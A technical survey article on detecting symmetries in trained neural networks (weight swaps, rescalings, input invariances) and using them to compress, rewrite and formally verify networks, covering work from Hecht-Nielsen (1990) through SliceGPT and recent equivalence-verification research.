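# Finding symmetries and algorithms in trained neural networks and rewriting the networks to use them

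## What it means to find a symmetry in a network and rewrite the network with it

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the function's outputs on a collection of examples are close to the desired ones. Nobody designs the resulting function by hand, but it often has regularities that nobody asked for. For example, an image classifier may give the same answer when a picture is rotated, two of its internal units may do the same job, and a network trained on arithmetic may carry out a short algorithm.

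Researchers have developed methods for finding such regularities after training and rewriting the network to make them explicit. They do this partly to make the network smaller and faster, and partly in the hope that the rewritten version will make it easier to prove things about the original. The work starts with weight changes that leave the output unchanged (1990). It continues with testing for known symmetries, recovering unknown ones, and extracting formulas and code from weights, and then moves to proofs, decompiled transformers and guarantees for larger models.

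### Layers, weights and ReLU

A standard network passes its input through a series of layers of units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, sums the results, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer of these neurons with input h computes max(0, Wh + b), where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector b holds the biases. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers.

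A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space is divided into regions, and within each region every neuron stays either on or off, so the output is a linear function of the input. A proof about the network can therefore handle each region separately, but this is difficult when there are many regions, and n neurons allow up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns.

### Symmetries of the input

A symmetry of a network is a transformation of its inputs or weights that leaves its behaviour unchanged or changes it in a known way. Symmetries come in families called groups, whose members can be combined or undone to give other members of the same group. For example, the rotations of the plane about the origin form a continuous group called SO(2). Rotating by 30 degrees and then by 60 is the same as rotating by 90, turning back by the same angle undoes any rotation, and rotating by zero does nothing. Other groups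 are finite, such as the three rotations and three reflections that map an equilateral triangle onto itself. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the full definition of a group, which also requires that the result of a chain of transformations does not depend on how they are grouped.

For an input x and a transformation g, gx is the transformed input. A network f is invariant under a group of transformations if the output stays the same when the input is transformed, so that f(gx) = f(x) for every g in the group and every x. It is equivariant if the output transforms in a matching way, so that f(gx) = g f(x). For example, a network that takes a point in the plane and returns its distance from the origin is invariant under rotation. A network that doubles the point's coordinates is equivariant under rotation, because rotating the input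 by 40 degrees rotates the output by 40 degrees.

Nobody can check a continuous group one angle at a time, so the usual approach is to look at an infinitesimally small transformation. Rotating the point (x, y) by a tiny angle ε moves it to roughly (x − εy, y + εx). The displacement is ε times Jv, where v is the point and J is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). J is the generator of the rotations. To get a full-sized rotation back, exponentiate:

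exp(θJ) = I + θJ + θ²J²/2 + … = cos θ · I + sin θ · J

Because J² = −I, the series simplifies to exactly the matrix for a rotation by θ. *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery* (2023) gives the general version: exponentiating weighted sums of a few generators yields the elements of a connected continuous group. For rotations in n dimensions, the generators are the antisymmetric matrices, those with A + Aᵀ = 0. *LieGG* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2022) derives this condition from the symmetry of a sphere.

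We can write rotation invariance as a condition on derivatives. A differentiable function f of the plane is rotation-invariant if −y · ∂f/∂x + x · ∂f/∂y = 0 at every point, so we can check one equation at each point instead of infinitely many angles. For f = x² + y², the left side is −2xy + 2xy = 0. This method doesn't work for reflections. On the number line, no succession of tiny linear steps turns x into −x, because such steps multiply x by exp(ta), which is always positive. We therefore have to test a reflection directly, by checking whether f(−x) = f(x).

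Trained networks rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly, so Moskalev and colleagues treat learned invariance as a matter of degree and measure it as the average squared difference between f(gx) and f(x) over a dataset. This measure covers only the inputs in the dataset, and the network could be more or less invariant on others.

### Symmetries of the weights

A weight symmetry changes the network's weights, rather than its input, without changing the function the network computes. For example, swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same. In a layer of 100 neurons, reordering alone gives 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, settings of the weights that compute the same function. If the neurons use ReLU, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c also preserves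 the function, because the two changes cancel. If they use the S-shaped function tanh instead, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights has the same effect.

People use the phrase "symmetry of a network" for both weight symmetries and input symmetries, but the two are evidence of different things. Weight symmetries such as neuron swaps and rescalings come with the architecture. Even a network with random weights or one trained on noise has them, so they aren't evidence of what training achieved. An input symmetry depends on the particular values of the weights, so unless a designer built it in, the network learned it. Zhao and colleagues also list looser variants of weight symmetry, such as changes that preserve the output only on a given batch of data or only on average over a distribution, which can't be used in a proof about all inputs.

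Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022) connect the two kinds of symmetry in *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, which covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and finite groups of rotations and reflections. After removing redundant neurons and standardising the scale of the rest, they prove that such a network can be invariant only if transforming the input amounts to permuting its hidden neurons, possibly with some signs reversed. For rotations of the plane by multiples of 60 degrees, there are two basic designs. One has six neurons whose weight vectors point 60 degrees apart, so a 60-degree rotation maps each weight vector to the next. The other has three neurons and a linear term that compensates for the reversed signs.

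So in this shallow case, an input symmetry leaves a visible pattern in the weights, but the theorem does not cover deeper networks. Standardising the weights matters because terms such as 0.5 · ReLU(−2x) and ReLU(−x) are equal for every x but have different raw weights.

### Detect, rewrite, check

Most of the work follows the same three steps: detect a regularity, rewrite the network in a structured form that makes the regularity explicit, and check the rewriting against the original. The structured forms in use are:

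- a smaller network, after merging or deleting neurons
- a network with tied weights, where the symmetry holds by construction because certain weights must be equal
- a formula
- a state machine, meaning a list of states and a rule for moving between them as each new symbol arrives
- a program, in an ordinary programming language or a special-purpose one

Researchers can detect a symmetry with an unreliable method, such as a hunch, a plot or a search that sometimes fails, because a sound check will expose a wrong guess. The reliability of the result then depends on what "check" means, and the literature uses the word for three quite different strengths of agreement.

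Two models are exactly equivalent if they give the same output on every input in a stated domain. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) defines this both for all real inputs and for a bounded domain, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Its algorithm uses an optimisation solver to find neurons that are off for every input in the domain, or on for every input. It deletes the neurons that are always off and merges some of those that are always on. The number of neurons it can remove depends heavily on training. In digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it removed about 37 neurons from one layer and 25 from the other when training had included a fairly strong penalty on large weights, and none when training had no such penalty.

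A weaker standard is agreement within a proven error. Two networks are ε-equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the set. Classifiers can instead be held to Top-1 equivalence, which requires the same top-ranked class on every input. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding ε-equivalence of ReLU networks is coNP-complete, and Teuber, Kern and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). So a counterexample is quick to confirm, but no known method can always determine quickly whether one exists.

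It helps to track the difference between the networks directly, because knowing only that both outputs lie between 0 and 1 still allows them to differ by as much as 1. Teuber and colleagues bound the difference layer by layer. Their tool ran at least several times faster than competing tools in the median for ε-equivalence, but the method did not help for Top-1 equivalence.

A proven error bound can also give a guarantee in only one direction. The method in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) merges neurons that behave alike and includes the resulting error in the reduced network as intervals. If the reduced network can never reach an unsafe output, neither can the original. But the reduced network may reach an unsafe output even when the original can't, because the intervals may be too wide.

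The weakest check is match accuracy, the share of sampled inputs on which the structured form gives the same answer as the original. It takes little compute and works for models of any size. If 3,000 random inputs all match, we can be 95% confident that the models disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs from the same source. This bound doesn't apply to inputs from other sources or to inputs an adversary chooses to make the models disagree.

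### What verification means

Verifying a network means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set. If the set is small, you can run the network on every input in it, but the set is usually infinite. In a typical query, the verifier tries to prove that the predicted label for one image never changes when each pixel varies by up to 1/255. It returns a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

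In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call the verification of networks an "open problem", though the tools have become good at the queries people set them. The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, and the benchmark networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Most of those queries concern a small neighbourhood of one input or part of the input space. One benchmark covers the entire input space, but that space has only two to six dimensions. Even queries about small neighbourhoods can take a long time. Of 60,000 such queries about image classifiers trained to be robust, 2,994 remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

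A symmetry claim such as f(x) = f(−x) compares two runs of one network, and an equivalence claim compares two networks. Both were awkward to state for these tools because the standard query language allowed only one network with one input and one output. Users worked around this by combining copies into a larger artificial network. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) extended the language to express both kinds of claim directly.

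A symmetry that is exact in real arithmetic may be only approximate on a computer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) distinguishes the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed one, which rounds at every step. Roy and colleagues point out that solvers often treat networks as real-valued despite this rounding. Even swapping two neurons can change the last digits of an output, because rounded sums depend on the order of addition.

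### A two-neuron example

Take one input and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

We can detect the symmetry by replacing x with −x. Each neuron then computes what the other computed before, so the sum stays the same and f(−x) = f(x). This sign flip is an input symmetry. It holds in this network because flipping the input has the same effect as swapping the two neurons, and that swap is a weight symmetry.

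When x is positive, only ReLU(x) is on and the output is x, and when x is negative, only ReLU(−x) is on and the output is −x. The network can therefore be rewritten as f(x) = |x|, which is exactly equivalent for all real numbers. Because ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − x, it can also be rewritten as 2 · ReLU(x) − x, a smaller network with a single neuron and a linear term. This is the standardised version in the sense of Agrawal and Ostrowski, and the flip reverses the sign of its one remaining neuron.

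Suppose the property to prove is that f(x) ≤ 1 for every x in [−1, 1]. A verifier might start by bounding each neuron separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2, which is too weak a bound. The standard remedy is to split the domain. On [0, 1], the neuron ReLU(−x) outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. The verifier could do a similar calculation on [−1, 0], but the symmetry f(x) = f(−x) extends the bound to that half, so only half the domain needs checking. With symmetry under 60-degree rotations, a sixth of the plane would be enough, and for a function of n inputs that doesn't depend on the sign of any of them, 1/2ⁿ of the domain would be enough.

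Then change one weight slightly, from −1 to −1.01:

f̃(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−1.01x)

The function is unchanged on [0, 1], so the bound of 1 still holds there. But f̃(−1) = 1.01, so the bound fails on the full interval, and checking only [0, 1] and assuming exact symmetry would give a false result. To fix the proof, we add an error term to the bound. For x in [0, 1], f̃(−x) − f̃(x) = 0.01x, so the values at x and −x differ by at most 0.01, and the half-domain proof gives f̃(x) ≤ 1 + 0.01 on all of [−1, 1].

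Whether that is good enough depends on the slack in the property. We could still easily prove that the output stays below 1.1. With no slack, even the choice of which half to check can matter. If the weight had moved to −0.99, the original bound of 1 would still be true, but checking [0, 1] and adding the error of 0.01 would give 1.01, which is too high to prove it. Checking [−1, 0] would give 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, which is just enough.

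Replacing f̃ with the formula |x| gives a similar result. The formula is exact for x ≥ 0 and within 0.01 of f̃ on the rest of the interval. If outputs of at least 0.5 are classified as "yes", the network and the formula disagree only for x between −0.5 and about −0.495, which is 0.25% of the interval. A test on 100 random inputs would have a more than 75% chance of finding no disagreement.

Here the error term came from one line of algebra, but in a deep network someone has to prove that it holds for every input in the half-domain. That proof is itself a verification query about two copies of the network, and it may well take more compute than checking the other half directly.

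## Weight changes that leave the output unchanged, and the compression they allow (from 1990)

Swapping neurons gives every network many reordered copies with the same output. In 1990 Robert Hecht-Nielsen concluded that a search for good weights therefore needs to cover only a region of weight space that contains at least one copy of each network. For networks with one hidden layer of h neurons, he constructed such a region that takes up only 1/h of the space, as Zhao and colleagues recount in their survey. He also proved that a minimal region exists, in which no symmetry connects any two points.

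That left open whether swaps explain every case in which two sets of weights compute the same function. Héctor Sussmann answered this in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. For almost all settings of the weights, two networks of the same size compute the same function only if we can turn one into the other by swapping hidden neurons and flipping their signs. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! orders and 2¹⁰⁰ choices of sign, so about 10¹⁸⁸ settings compute the same function. A year later An Mei Chen, Haw-minn Lu and Hecht-Nielsen, and separately Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel, published similar results for tanh networks with several hidden layers, under some conditions on the weights.

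ReLU networks have more freedom, since rescaling gives each neuron a continuous family of equivalent weights. Swaps and rescaling also don't cover every weight change that leaves the output unchanged. For example, a neuron in the second hidden layer gets its inputs from other ReLUs, so those inputs are never negative. If its weights and bias are all negative, it stays off whatever the network's input is. We can then nudge any of its weights without affecting the output, and most of these nudges are neither swaps nor rescalings. Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and David Rolnick (2023) call such extra freedom "hidden symmetries". In their experiments, the chance that a network has none rose with the width of its layers and fell with its depth. For networks with a single hidden layer, Henning Petzka and colleagues proved in 2020 that there are no extra symmetries unless two neurons switch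 on and off at exactly the same boundary.

Linear parts of a network allow even more weight changes. If one matrix directly follows another, then W₂W₁ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gW₁) for every invertible matrix g, so we can apply any invertible linear map to the intermediate values without changing the output. Researchers who turn recurrent networks into code first use this freedom to put the weights into a simpler form.

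### Removing dead units and merging duplicates

Sussmann's theorem says "almost all" because some networks have spare neurons, which allow further changes. These are also the networks that we can shrink without changing the function. Sussmann proved that a tanh network with one hidden layer and one input can lose a neuron in this way exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

- a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, so it contributes nothing
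- a neuron's incoming weight is zero, so it contributes a constant
- two neurons have the same incoming weight and the same bias
- two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, gives an algorithm that uses these conditions to find the smallest equivalent network. Suppose we have five hidden neurons:

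f(x) = 2tanh(3x) + 5tanh(−3x) + 4tanh(0·x + 1) + 6tanh(x + 2) + 6tanh(−x − 2)

1. Remove the neurons with zero incoming weight. The third neuron always contributes 4tanh(1), or about 3.05, so we delete it and add 3.05 to the output bias.
2. Merge duplicates and mirror images. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the first two neurons combine into 2tanh(3x) + 5tanh(−3x) = 2tanh(3x) − 5tanh(3x) = −3tanh(3x). The last two combine into 6tanh(x + 2) − 6tanh(x + 2), which is a neuron with outgoing weight zero.
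3. Remove the neurons with zero outgoing weight, which deletes the last pair.

This leaves f(x) = −3tanh(3x) + 3.05, with one neuron. The third step has to come last because merging can create new zeros, as it did here. Farrugia-Roberts defines the rank of a network as the smallest number of hidden neurons that can compute its function, so this network has rank 1. Sorting the neurons by incoming weight and bias puts duplicates next to each other, so the algorithm's running time for h neurons grows only as h log h.

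The conditions require exact equality. If we picked weights at random from a continuous range, the probability of satisfying any of them would be zero. Training doesn't pick weights at random, and Stephen Casper and colleagues (2021) found many nearly redundant neurons in trained networks. These neurons had weak or correlated outputs and could be removed or merged without much effect on performance, but they didn't meet the conditions exactly.

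To study near-redundancy, Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank as the lowest rank we can reach by moving each weight and bias by at most ε. A greedy algorithm gives an upper bound on it. The algorithm puts each neuron in turn into an existing group if it lies within ε of the neuron that started the group. Otherwise the neuron starts a new group. The resulting bound can be too high. For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and three neurons have equal biases, outgoing weights of 1 and incoming weights of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The algorithm starts a group at 3.0, adds 3.1 to it, and then starts a second group for 3.2. But moving all three incoming weights to 3.1 would let them merge into one neuron.

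Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid all such mistakes unless P = NP. He treats each neuron as a point in the plane, with its incoming weight and bias as coordinates. Merging the neurons into r groups then amounts to covering the points with r squares of side 2ε, and he shows how to place the points so that r squares can cover them only if a given logical formula has a solution.

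He also warns against reading too much into this worst-case result, which concerns networks built to be difficult. Simple algorithms often do well on real instances of NP-complete problems such as clustering, and trained networks may be easy too. Even a poor upper bound on the proximate rank is useful, since it proves that a smaller network exists nearby. A high proximate rank doesn't rule out a smaller network elsewhere, because a quite different set of weights could compute a similar function with fewer neurons.

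### Units that are stable on a bounded domain

If the inputs are bounded, a ReLU network can have spare neurons that don't meet any of Sussmann's conditions. The 2020 method of Serra and colleagues deletes neurons that are always off and merges some that are always on. Merging works because an always-on ReLU is a linear function. Let the inputs x and y lie between 0 and 1, and take the neurons ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(y + 1) and ReLU(x + y + 1). All three are always on, and the third equals the sum of the first two minus 1. We can delete the third, add its outgoing weight to those of the other two, and subtract that same weight from the bias in the next layer. This preserves the output for inputs in the stated range, but can change it outside that range. At x = −3 and y = 3, the third neuron outputs 1, but the expression that replaced it gives 3.

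We can merge an always-on neuron into other always-on neurons in its layer only if its incoming weights are a linear combination of theirs. If every neuron left in a layer is always on, the layer is linear and we can fold it into the next one, though Serra and colleagues don't expect this in a trained network unless the domain is very small.

The difficult part is proving that a neuron is stable, meaning always on or always off. For each neuron, a solver has to find the largest and smallest values that can reach the ReLU. If the largest is at most 0, the neuron is always off, and if the smallest is at least 0, it is always on. Each of these problems includes a yes-or-no variable for every neuron in the earlier layers, so the solving time rises steeply with the size of the network.

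Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, replaced these many problems with a single one. Two inputs are enough to prove a neuron unstable, one that turns it on and one that turns it off, so running the training set through the network rules out many neurons in seconds. The solver then searches for an input that puts as many of the remaining neurons as possible into a state they haven't yet been in, and repeats this until it proves that no input can do so for any of them. The neurons still left are stable. The median speed-up over the 2020 method was 83 times on handwritten digits and 183 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

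This allowed them to compress networks with two hidden layers of 800 neurons or five of 100. For the larger digit classifiers, they could remove about 20% of the neurons and 40% of the connections while matching the accuracy of networks trained without a penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-10 they removed up to 56% of the connections. As in the earlier work, the savings depend on training with a penalty on large weights. They say the method isn't applicable to very large networks because it relies on the solver.

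The size of a weight seems to be a poor guide to whether it can be removed. Magnitude pruning, a common method, deletes the smallest weights first, but the exact method removed some connections so large that magnitude pruning would have kept them until it had deleted 99% of the network.

A shortcut is to skip the solver and treat a neuron as stable if it never changes state on the training set, but the resulting network is no longer exactly equivalent to the original. By this test, about 32% of the neurons in the digit classifiers looked stable, and about 1 in 86 of those then changed state on the test images. This error rate is small, but nobody knows how much the two networks' outputs could differ on other inputs.

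Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, make a similar trade deliberately. They look for neurons that are in the same state on at least 90% of sampled inputs, and shift the bias to keep the neuron in that state on all the samples if a small enough shift will do so. They also merge neurons whose outputs are almost proportional, and adjust the next layer's biases to cancel the average error. They want to speed up optimisation problems that contain a neural network, such as the design of a plant for sustainable aviation fuel. On that problem, the reduced networks cut computing time by 40% to 50%, and the solutions were within 1% of the reference. The method has no proven bound on the error, unlike the interval method of *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*.

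### Rotating a transformer and deleting directions

Large language models are far too big for these solvers. The best-known way to use a weight symmetry on them is to take an exact step and then a lossy one.

Language models are usually transformers. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, often with several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a series of blocks, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. The running total is called the residual stream. Between blocks, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length, up to a constant.

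Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that we can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's output. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, that is, a rotation or reflection, with QᵀQ = I. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so for a row vector x,

RMSNorm(xQ)Qᵀ = RMSNorm(x)

For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). If we first rotate it by 90 degrees to (−4, 3), dividing by 5 gives (−0.8, 0.6), and rotating back gives (0.6, 0.8) again.

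To rotate a whole model, we multiply the matrix that produces the initial vectors by Q. Each block begins and ends with a matrix multiplication, so we can build Qᵀ into its first matrix to undo the rotation and Q into its last to restore it. The attention mechanism and the nonlinear functions inside the block then receive the same numbers as before. We also build Qᵀ into the matrix that produces the model's predictions. Some transformers use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and rescales each coordinate, but these operations are linear, so we can move them into the neighbouring matrices. The rotation is therefore a weight symmetry: in real arithmetic, it leaves the output exactly unchanged for every input.

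Rotating the model doesn't make it smaller, but it makes deletion less harmful. Suppose the vectors in a two-dimensional residual stream all lie close to a diagonal line, like (5, 5.1) and (−3, −2.9). Deleting either coordinate would lose a lot of information. If we rotate by 45 degrees first, (5, 5.1) becomes roughly (7.14, 0.07), and we can delete the second coordinate while losing little.

SliceGPT does this in thousands of dimensions. It runs sample text through the model, uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the vectors are largest on average, and rotates the model so that these directions come first. It then deletes the last coordinates, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices, which is the lossy step. Ashkboos and colleagues found that deleting the smallest columns without a rotation made the model useless after just a few columns.

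The best directions differ from block to block, so each block gets its own rotation. The model then needs an extra matrix between blocks to convert from one rotation to the next. With these matrices, the rotated model still computes exactly the same output, but the added weights reduce the savings. Removing 30% of the directions from LLAMA-2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, left about 51.6 billion weights.

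With 25% of the directions removed and no retraining, LLAMA-2 70B kept 96% of its average accuracy on a set of common-sense and science questions. OPT 66B kept 99%, and the much smaller Phi-2 kept 87%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token, rose from 3.32 to 4.60 for LLAMA-2 70B. Computation per token on consumer graphics cards fell to 64% of the original.

These results are for models that are now old. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, tested SliceGPT on somewhat newer ones and proposed a better way to choose directions. SliceGPT deletes the directions in which the vectors are smallest, but a model's predictions may depend heavily on a small component. The new method also estimates how strongly the predictions react to a slight change in each direction. For a single direction u, it minimises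 the product

(uᵀCu)(uᵀHu)

where C describes the average size of the vectors and H the sensitivity of the output. If one direction has size 1 and sensitivity 10, and another has size 2 and sensitivity 1, SliceGPT deletes the first and the new method deletes the second. For one direction the authors can solve this problem exactly. For many at once they minimise an upper bound, using five different weightings of C and H, and keep the best result.

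The table shows Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's scores in per cent. The first two score columns are for GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and the last two are for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely.

| Directions removed | Maths, SliceGPT | Maths, output-aware | Instructions, SliceGPT | Instructions, output-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.3 | 85.3 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
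| 10% | 80.3 | 81.4 | 63.4 | 65.8 |
| 20% | 74.0 | 75.1 | 54.2 | 56.8 |
| 25% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| 30% | 52.8 | 55.1 | 42.7 | 44.2 |

The new method outperforms SliceGPT at every level of deletion from 10% to 30%, and it took only 11 minutes longer to choose the directions (74 minutes, compared with 63). But the improvement is small compared with the loss from deletion. Removing 30% of the directions lowered the model's maths score by more than a third with either method, so the deleted directions were not redundant, even though the symmetry made it possible to delete them. The true saving is also below 30% because of the extra matrices between blocks.

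*QuaRot* (2024) applies the same kind of rotation before rounding a model's numbers to 4 bits, since a rotation can spread out unusually large values that would otherwise make the rounding coarse. Here too, the rotation leaves the model's output unchanged, and the loss comes from the rounding.

### Replacing a dense matrix with a structured product

Another way to shrink a model is to keep the size of its layers but restrict the form of their matrices. *Monarch* (2022) uses products of two block-diagonal matrices, with fixed reorderings of the coordinates in between. A block-diagonal matrix is zero except for square blocks along its diagonal. For a 16 × 16 matrix, a factor with four 4 × 4 blocks has 64 nonzero entries, so the two factors need 128 numbers instead of the 256 in a full matrix. Without the reorderings, the first four inputs could affect only the first four outputs.

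To convert a trained model, *Monarch* projects each dense matrix onto the set of such products and then trains the model further to recover accuracy. *An Empirical Investigation of Matrix Factorization Methods for Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) describes the projection as reordering the entries of the matrix, cutting it into blocks and replacing each block with a low-rank approximation, stored as a product of thinner matrices. The result typically has 25% to 50% as many weights as the dense version. The projection is lossy unless the reordered blocks already have low rank, and training gives no particular reason to expect that.

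Rotating the residual stream gives a model that computes exactly the same function with different weight matrices, some of which may be closer to a structured form than the originals. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) searches for rotations that make the weights easier to approximate with structured matrices, then makes the approximation. It treats SliceGPT as a special case.

### Symmetries that hold only on a batch

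People found all the symmetries described so far by working through the algebra of the architecture. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) automates the search. It looks mostly for data-dependent symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the outputs on a particular batch of inputs but not necessarily on others.

They also give an explicit construction that shows where these symmetries come from. It applies to a layer with more than k hidden neurons, where k is the number of inputs in the batch. The construction uses k neurons as compensators and changes the weights of one other neuron arbitrarily. This alters the layer's output on the k inputs, and adjusting the compensators' outgoing weights cancels the alterations. For each output of the layer, the adjustments must satisfy k linear equations in k unknowns, which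 have exactly one solution as long as the compensators' activations on the batch form an invertible matrix.

With a batch of one input we need just one compensator. Let

f(x) = tanh(x) + tanh(2x)

and suppose we want to preserve the output at x = 1. If we double the first outgoing weight, the output there rises by tanh(1), or about 0.762. The second neuron's activation is tanh(2), or about 0.964, so we have to lower its outgoing weight by 0.762/0.964, which is about 0.79. The new network is

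g(x) = 2tanh(x) + 0.21tanh(2x)

Both networks output about 1.726 at x = 1. At x = 3, however, f outputs about 2.00 and g about 2.20.

Zhao and colleagues prove that, for one class of batch-preserving changes, any change can be broken into a finite sequence of steps that each affect at most k + 1 neurons, however many neurons the full change involves. This makes an automatic search more practical, because it can work on a few neurons at a time. If their combined output on the batch stays the same, so does the full network's.

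The search trains a second neural network to transform the weights of the first. One part of the training objective penalises any first-order change in the outputs, which is the derivative test for rotation invariance applied to weights instead of inputs. Another part penalises any difference between the effect of making two transformations in a row and that of making the combined one. The researchers first tested the method on small networks with known symmetries, where it approximately recovered the rescaling of ReLU neurons and the reversible mixing in linear networks.

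They then applied it to Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. For a fixed text of 16 tokens, the learned transformation changed one neuron's incoming weights and bias in a single layer and adjusted the outgoing weights of 16 neurons to compensate. The selected weights moved by a median of 0.069%. The model's outputs on the text drifted about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Without the compensation, the same change to the first neuron made the drift 49 times larger. The method had therefore learned to compensate, but only approximately. Solving the equations directly would cancel the change up to rounding.

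These results do not show that the output stays the same on all inputs. The construction works because the layer has more adjustable weights than the number of conditions the batch imposes, which is equally true of an untrained network. In a small test network, the transformed weights changed the output much more on fresh inputs than on the batch. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so any batch contains only a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁷⁵ possible 16-token texts.

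If a network's output is proved to stay below 1 for every input, the same bound holds for every version of the network produced by swaps, sign flips, rescalings or rotations, because they all compute the same function. If a change preserves the output only on a batch, the bound still holds for that batch but has to be proved again for other inputs. The exception is a finite domain with fewer inputs than the layer has neurons, because the batch can then include every possible input.

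## Testing trained networks for known symmetries (from 2009)

The direct way to find out whether a trained network has an input symmetry is to name a transformation, such as a rotation, apply it to some inputs and compare what the network does before and after. (Finding symmetries nobody named in advance needs other tools, such as LieGG by Moskalev and colleagues.)

A neuron that never changes is perfectly invariant and also useless, so a test has to tell it apart from one that recognises the same object at several angles. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, did this with a ratio. They set each neuron's threshold so that it fires on about 1% of random inputs. Then they took the inputs that excite it most, transformed them slightly, and counted how often it still fired:

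score = (firing rate on transformed copies) / (firing rate on random inputs)

A neuron that fires on 30% of the transformed copies scores 0.30/0.01 = 30. One that fires on everything would score only 1.

The tests used striped patterns and video, where frames a fraction of a second apart show the same scene slightly moved or turned. Video made it possible to test invariance to an object turning in depth, which is hard to imitate by editing pixels. In stacked autoencoders, which learn layer by layer to reconstruct their input, invariance rose only modestly with depth. In a convolutional network with built-in tolerance to small shifts, the invariance score for turning in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second.

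### Predicting the features of a transformed image

A hidden layer can respect a rotation without being invariant to it, if its features change in an orderly way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for such changes by fitting a map. If φ(x) is the list of features that a layer computes from image x, they wanted one map M that works for every image:

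φ(gx) ≈ Mφ(x)

If the features retain all the information in the image, some M always exists, because we could reconstruct the image, transform it and compute the features again. Since the existence of M therefore proves little, they required M to be linear (plus a constant), with each new feature depending only on old features near the matching position.

They tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network that classifies photos. They gave it transformed photos, used the fitted map to undo the transformation at one layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. The table shows the percentage of these photos it misclassified. It misclassified 43% of untransformed photos.

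| Layer with the correction | Left-right flip | Upside-down flip | 90-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 44 |
| 3 | 45 | 46 | 47 |
| 5 | 44 | 51 | 53 |

AlexNet hardly needed a correction for left-right flips, and by layer 5 almost all of its channels were approximately invariant to them. Only 18% of the layer 5 channels were approximately invariant to upside-down flips. A correction in layer 1 recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to upside-down flips, while one in layer 5 recovered much less. The corrections were maps fitted to give correct classifications, and in the deeper layers they reproduced the features less well than maps fitted for that purpose. Good accuracy after a correction therefore doesn't show that the layer is strictly equivariant.

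The behaviour of individual neurons may explain why simple maps work. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a classifier trained on the large photo collection ImageNet. Its early layers contain many copies of the same feature, such as curve detectors in ten orientations. When a curve is rotated, one detector stops responding and another starts, so the rotation acts roughly as a reordering of neurons. The paper also reports circle detectors in several sizes, colour detectors in several hues and, in the middle layers, detectors for left- and right-facing dog snouts.

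The weights follow the same pattern. If T takes each neuron to its rotated copy, then

weight from a to b ≈ weight from T(a) to T(b)

Designers of symmetric networks impose this rule exactly by tying the weights. In InceptionV1 it holds only approximately, and some families of copies have "holes" where a member is missing. Olah and colleagues picked some of their examples because the weights were unusually clean, so we can't tell from the examples how much of the network follows the rule.

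### The Lie derivative

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, replaced the fitted map with a calculation. Rotate the input by a small angle t, run the network, rotate the output back, and ask how fast the result changes at t = 0:

Lf(x) = d/dt [g₋ₜ f(gₜx)] at t = 0

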